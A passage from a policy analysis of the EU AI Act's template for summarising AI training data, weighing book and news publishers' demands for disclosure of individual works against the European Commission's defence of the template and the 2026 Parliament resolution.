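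OpenAI describes those sources only by category and names no domains. Google did the same for its Gemma 4 model, referring to websites in the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". The template's instruction is to "provide a list", with "example.com" as a model entry and a downloadable file as a suggested option. The law firm Pinsent Masons also understood it to mean that companies must compile and publish a list of websites. The companies could point to the Commission's explanatory notice, which describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form", but a few broad categories cannot reasonably be read as a list of the top 10% of domains. Publishers are therefore currently getting even less than the template promises. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent companies its first formal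 requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they included questions about copyright.

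## Why did the coalition reject the template, and does its case hold?

FEP and 39 other organisations rejected the template within a week. Their joint statement of 30 July 2025, which IFPI published, also criticised the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines for AI companies. The organisations denied that the template would provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used for training, and said that claiming otherwise was "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". They wanted the Commission to revisit the whole package, and the European Parliament and member states to challenge the process behind it.

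The Commission could hardly dispute the denial, since the template doesn't make companies identify works. The disagreement is about whether the Act requires them to, and the coalition said very little about that. It quoted the aim of helping rightsholders enforce their rights, but did not discuss any section of the template or propose a replacement. It gave more detail on the size of the creative and copyright-intensive industries, which it put at nearly 7% of EU GDP and nearly 17 million jobs. Those figures don't help anyone decide what "sufficiently detailed" means, though they might persuade a government to care about the issue.

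### The news industry's objections

Two other signatories were more specific in separate statements that FEP did not sign. News Media Europe, which represents news publishers, called the template "nothing more than a smokescreen" on the day it came out. It wanted companies to disclose every domain they had scraped, identify each licensed and unlicensed dataset, and answer rightsholders' requests for information by a deadline or face penalties. It also asked for clear consequences for companies that failed to comply in good faith.

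Most of these demands suit newspapers better than book publishers. The demand about datasets would probably help book publishers most, because companies would have to itemise the unlicensed private collections that they can now describe in a sentence or two.

News Media Europe also objected that companies could avoid disclosure entirely by invoking trade secrets. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) makes much the same complaint. This looks like a misreading. Nothing in the European Commission's explanatory notice lets a company omit required datasets or domains because it considers them secret. The Commission itself weighed trade secrets when it decided what each section of the template would require, and the critics had better grounds for objecting to the requirements it chose.

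### Is a list of works still a summary?

The coalition's main legal argument is that the summary should, under Recital 107, help rightsholders enforce their rights, and a publisher can't enforce its rights in a novel without knowing that a company copied it. In the notice, the Commission itself describes information about training content as "needed" to help rightsholders exercise their fundamental rights to intellectual property and to an effective remedy. It also set out to require more specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights "in a meaningful manner". A publisher could fairly answer that the title of a book meets this test better than almost anything the template does require.

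In paragraph 16 of the notice, the Commission replies that disclosing the specific works used would go beyond the Act, which obliges companies to provide "just a 'summary'". The Commission added the word "just", but its reading is sensible. The Commission doesn't claim that a summary can never include works, and the template invites companies to add "the sources of individual works" voluntarily.

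The summary's purpose does not easily overcome this. A law can help people enforce their rights without giving them everything they need to do so. Hanna Möllers, managing director of the German journalists' association DJV, accused the AI Office of disregarding Parliament's will "as set out in the AI Act". But Parliament had originally proposed a summary of the copyright-protected works used for training, and settled for a summary of the content used for training.

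The Commission also refers rightsholders to other remedies, in particular Article 8 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. That article lets a court order an infringer to reveal where infringing goods or services came from. But a publisher normally has to be in court over an infringement already, so the article is little use to a publisher still trying to find out whether a company copied its book.

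The coalition would have had a stronger case if it had concentrated on private datasets. Recital 107 gives "large private or public databases" as examples of what a company might list, so the drafters evidently expected companies to name some private collections. That is hard to reconcile with the template's exemption for unlicensed private datasets that aren't already publicly known. The Commission can reply that this is only an example, and that the recital also protects trade secrets. But the objection to the exemption doesn't depend on an unusual reading of "summary", and the coalition did not raise it in July.

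### Trade secrets

The Commission defends the rule on private datasets as part of a balance between transparency and trade secrets. It asks for the most detail about public datasets, because information about them is already public, and for little about licensed data, because the rightsholders are parties to the licences. It also lets companies keep the exact mix of their sources secret.

The reasoning about public and licensed data is mostly sound, although an author may not know about a licence that a collecting society has granted. It does not apply to unlicensed private datasets. Those rightsholders have signed no licence and usually have no other way to find out what a company used, so they need disclosure more than anyone. The Commission has protected the companies' secrets, but publishers learn most about public datasets, which they could already have downloaded and searched.

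The coalition did not mention trade secrets in its July statement. In March it had said that companies must not use them to hide infringements, but that doesn't settle how much the Commission should have required companies to disclose.

### The cost of disclosure

The Commission says it wanted to avoid "unnecessary burden" on companies, especially smaller ones. Neither the Commission nor the coalition estimated what a list of works would cost.

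The economic think tank Bruegel also criticized the rules, but its concern was the burden of licensing. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) argues that licensing would force AI companies to negotiate with millions of rightsholders, and that for many small web publishers the cost of a deal might exceed the fee. Bruegel therefore saw an advantage in listing only the main domains, which leaves out many of the sites least worth negotiating with. But it worried that this might bias training data against smaller European languages and cultures.

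This is an argument about licensing rather than disclosure, because a company doesn't have to negotiate with anyone to tell a publisher that it used a novel. Books also differ from the small websites Bruegel had in mind. Penguin Random House and HarperCollins alone accounted for about a quarter of the Books3 titles that Reisner identified, so a few deals could cover many books if the publishers held the necessary rights.

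Bruegel nevertheless agreed with the coalition that copyright enforcement had weakened. It credited this "subtle weakening" with persuading most of the big AI companies to sign the Code of Practice, although the limit on domains is in the template, not the Code. Bruegel considered the weakening a useful but imperfect compromise, while the coalition considered it a betrayal. Ideally, Bruegel would let AI models learn from anything legally accessible and apply copyright to what they produce.

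*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, also emphasises protection against infringing output but stays closer to current law. It defends the opt-out system as a compromise that spares companies from licensing every item while rightsholders keep control of their works. But a publisher keeps that control only if it can find out when a company has ignored its opt-out. Biga's defence of the system is therefore also a reason for some form of disclosure that covers individual works, though not necessarily a public list.

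The arguments about licensing costs and growth concern policy. They might justify changing the law, but neither they nor the coalition's employment figures can show how much the present Act requires. The disputes about private databases, trade secrets and the meaning of "summary" do depend on the legal text. The template's cost is partly a legal question, because Recital 107 asks for a "simple, effective" template, but the recital does not create a right to the cheapest possible one.

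### Parliament takes the publishers' side

In March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution that endorsed much of what the publishers wanted. The vote was 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

In Recital Y of its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament declared that transparency "must consist of an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content". This resembles the list FEP had asked for in 2023, extended to every kind of work. But the recitals of a resolution give Parliament's reasons, and its requests are in the numbered paragraphs, which are more cautious. There, Parliament recommended that the Commission keep working with AI companies and others "to improve the template" and asked for regular updates, but it did not ask for an itemised list in the template.

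Parliament asked for companies to report their use of protected works to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office, which could then notify rightsholders. This may be the most promising idea in the resolution, because a publisher could learn that its novel had been used while the full list stayed confidential. The idea also avoids the argument about the word "summary", since the list would be a separate document. The Commission would probably need a new law to require it.

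The intermediary would be a better answer to the trade secrets problem than Parliament's claim in Recital Y that merely revealing which third-party content a company used does not disclose a trade secret under EU law. That claim is too sweeping. The EU's trade secrets directive protects information if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A complete list of a company's training data could easily meet those conditions, even if the use of one novel would not.

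In paragraph 24, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a "rebuttable presumption". If a company had not fully met its transparency obligations, a court would presume that the company had used the publisher's novel unless the company proved otherwise. A company that lost would also have to pay the publisher's reasonable legal costs.

The presumption would suit book publishers, because a company that has kept its training data can search it for a novel, which the publisher cannot do. It would be harsher on a developer that had deleted its data or relied on a dataset it could no longer obtain. Biga counts such a presumption among the barriers that the opt-out system avoids. Bruegel had warned that trying to reform copyright law might backfire and produce such a presumption.

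A company would trigger the presumption by failing to meet the obligations "set out in this resolution", which go well beyond Article 53, so it could fill in the template perfectly and still fall short. A resolution can't impose obligations on companies, so the Commission would have to propose legislation for these obligations as well as for the presumption.

The Federation of European Publishers responded the same day with its own press release. It supported stronger transparency rules and the presumption, and suggested exploring statutory damages for mass infringement and new obligations for online platforms. It did not mention the itemised list.

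FEP's complaint had also changed since the previous summer. In July 2025, the coalition accused the Commission of betraying the Act. In March 2026, FEP wrote that the Act itself had done little to stop the lack of transparency, "due to insufficient transparency requirements and a lack of enforcement". If FEP meant the wording of the Act, this complaint is more convincing, but it partly excuses the Commission, which could not use a template to demand more than the Act allows. The complaint about enforcement was premature for the summaries, because the AI Office could not enforce that duty until August 2026.

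### The Commission's reply

The European Commission defended the template as "clear and uniform" in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*. It also wrote that the transparency duty aims to let rightsholders "assess the use of their content", which is very close to the test FEP and its allies had used since 2023. The document is dated 27 July 2026, but the Commission evidently wrote it earlier, since it refers to a code due in early June as still to come.

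The Commission then promised less, saying that rightsholders would be able to "better assess what data modalities and type of content was used", but not that they could identify individual works.

The Commission did not respond to the idea of an itemised list. It did not mention the presumption either, although it included paragraph 24 among the points it was answering. But it promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need to license their works and enforce their rights. This is a small concession, because the Commission would have no reason to look for other mechanisms if it were sure that the template provided enough information. It set no deadline, though, and did not commit to creating any such mechanisms.

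The reply is also awkward for AI companies that have described the websites they scraped only by category. The Commission wrote that summaries should include "a list of the top 10% of all domains" and did not repeat the phrase "summarised narrative form", which those companies might use as an excuse.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to check whether companies have filled in the template correctly and ask them to correct their summaries. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover if that turnover is above €500 million.

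These fines are for failing to provide a proper summary, and a company can provide one without naming any books. Better enforcement might get newspapers the list of domains they are entitled to, but it would help book publishers much less. They would still need a different template or a new law.

Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. They may leave gaps if information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, provided they explain why. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, is one of these models. Publishers may therefore have to wait longest for summaries of some of the models they have the best evidence about.

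In the notice, the Commission promised to review the template "where necessary" in light of practical experience, and it now has dozens of published summaries to learn from.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

German publishers renewed the demand for information about individual works at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October with the Börsenverein's *Frankfurter Appell*, which is not an FEP statement but has a similar aim. More than 150 book publishers called on the EU to make AI companies disclose the works they train on, according to The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026). They said they could not prove infringements without this information, and that most of them lacked the resources for long lawsuits against multinational companies.

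Dupuy (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, reports that the signatories also wanted policymakers to make existing rules effective before adding new ones. This is consistent with their request for disclosure of individual works only if the Act already requires such disclosure. On the Commission's reading it does not, so a duty to disclose individual works would be a new rule. At a panel the next day, Elizabeth Crossick of the academic publishing group RELX called many of the Act's requirements "very weak". She wanted stricter rules that apply before companies take content, because lawsuits come only afterwards.

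A case against Google shows how a lawsuit can fail for lack of evidence. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on a claim by the Hungarian press publisher Like Company. The opinion does not bind the court. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible. He considered the questions about Gemini's answers admissible because the chatbot had presumably used the articles to produce them. Like Company's articles were on the web, so a full list of scraped domains might have given the publisher some of the evidence it lacked.
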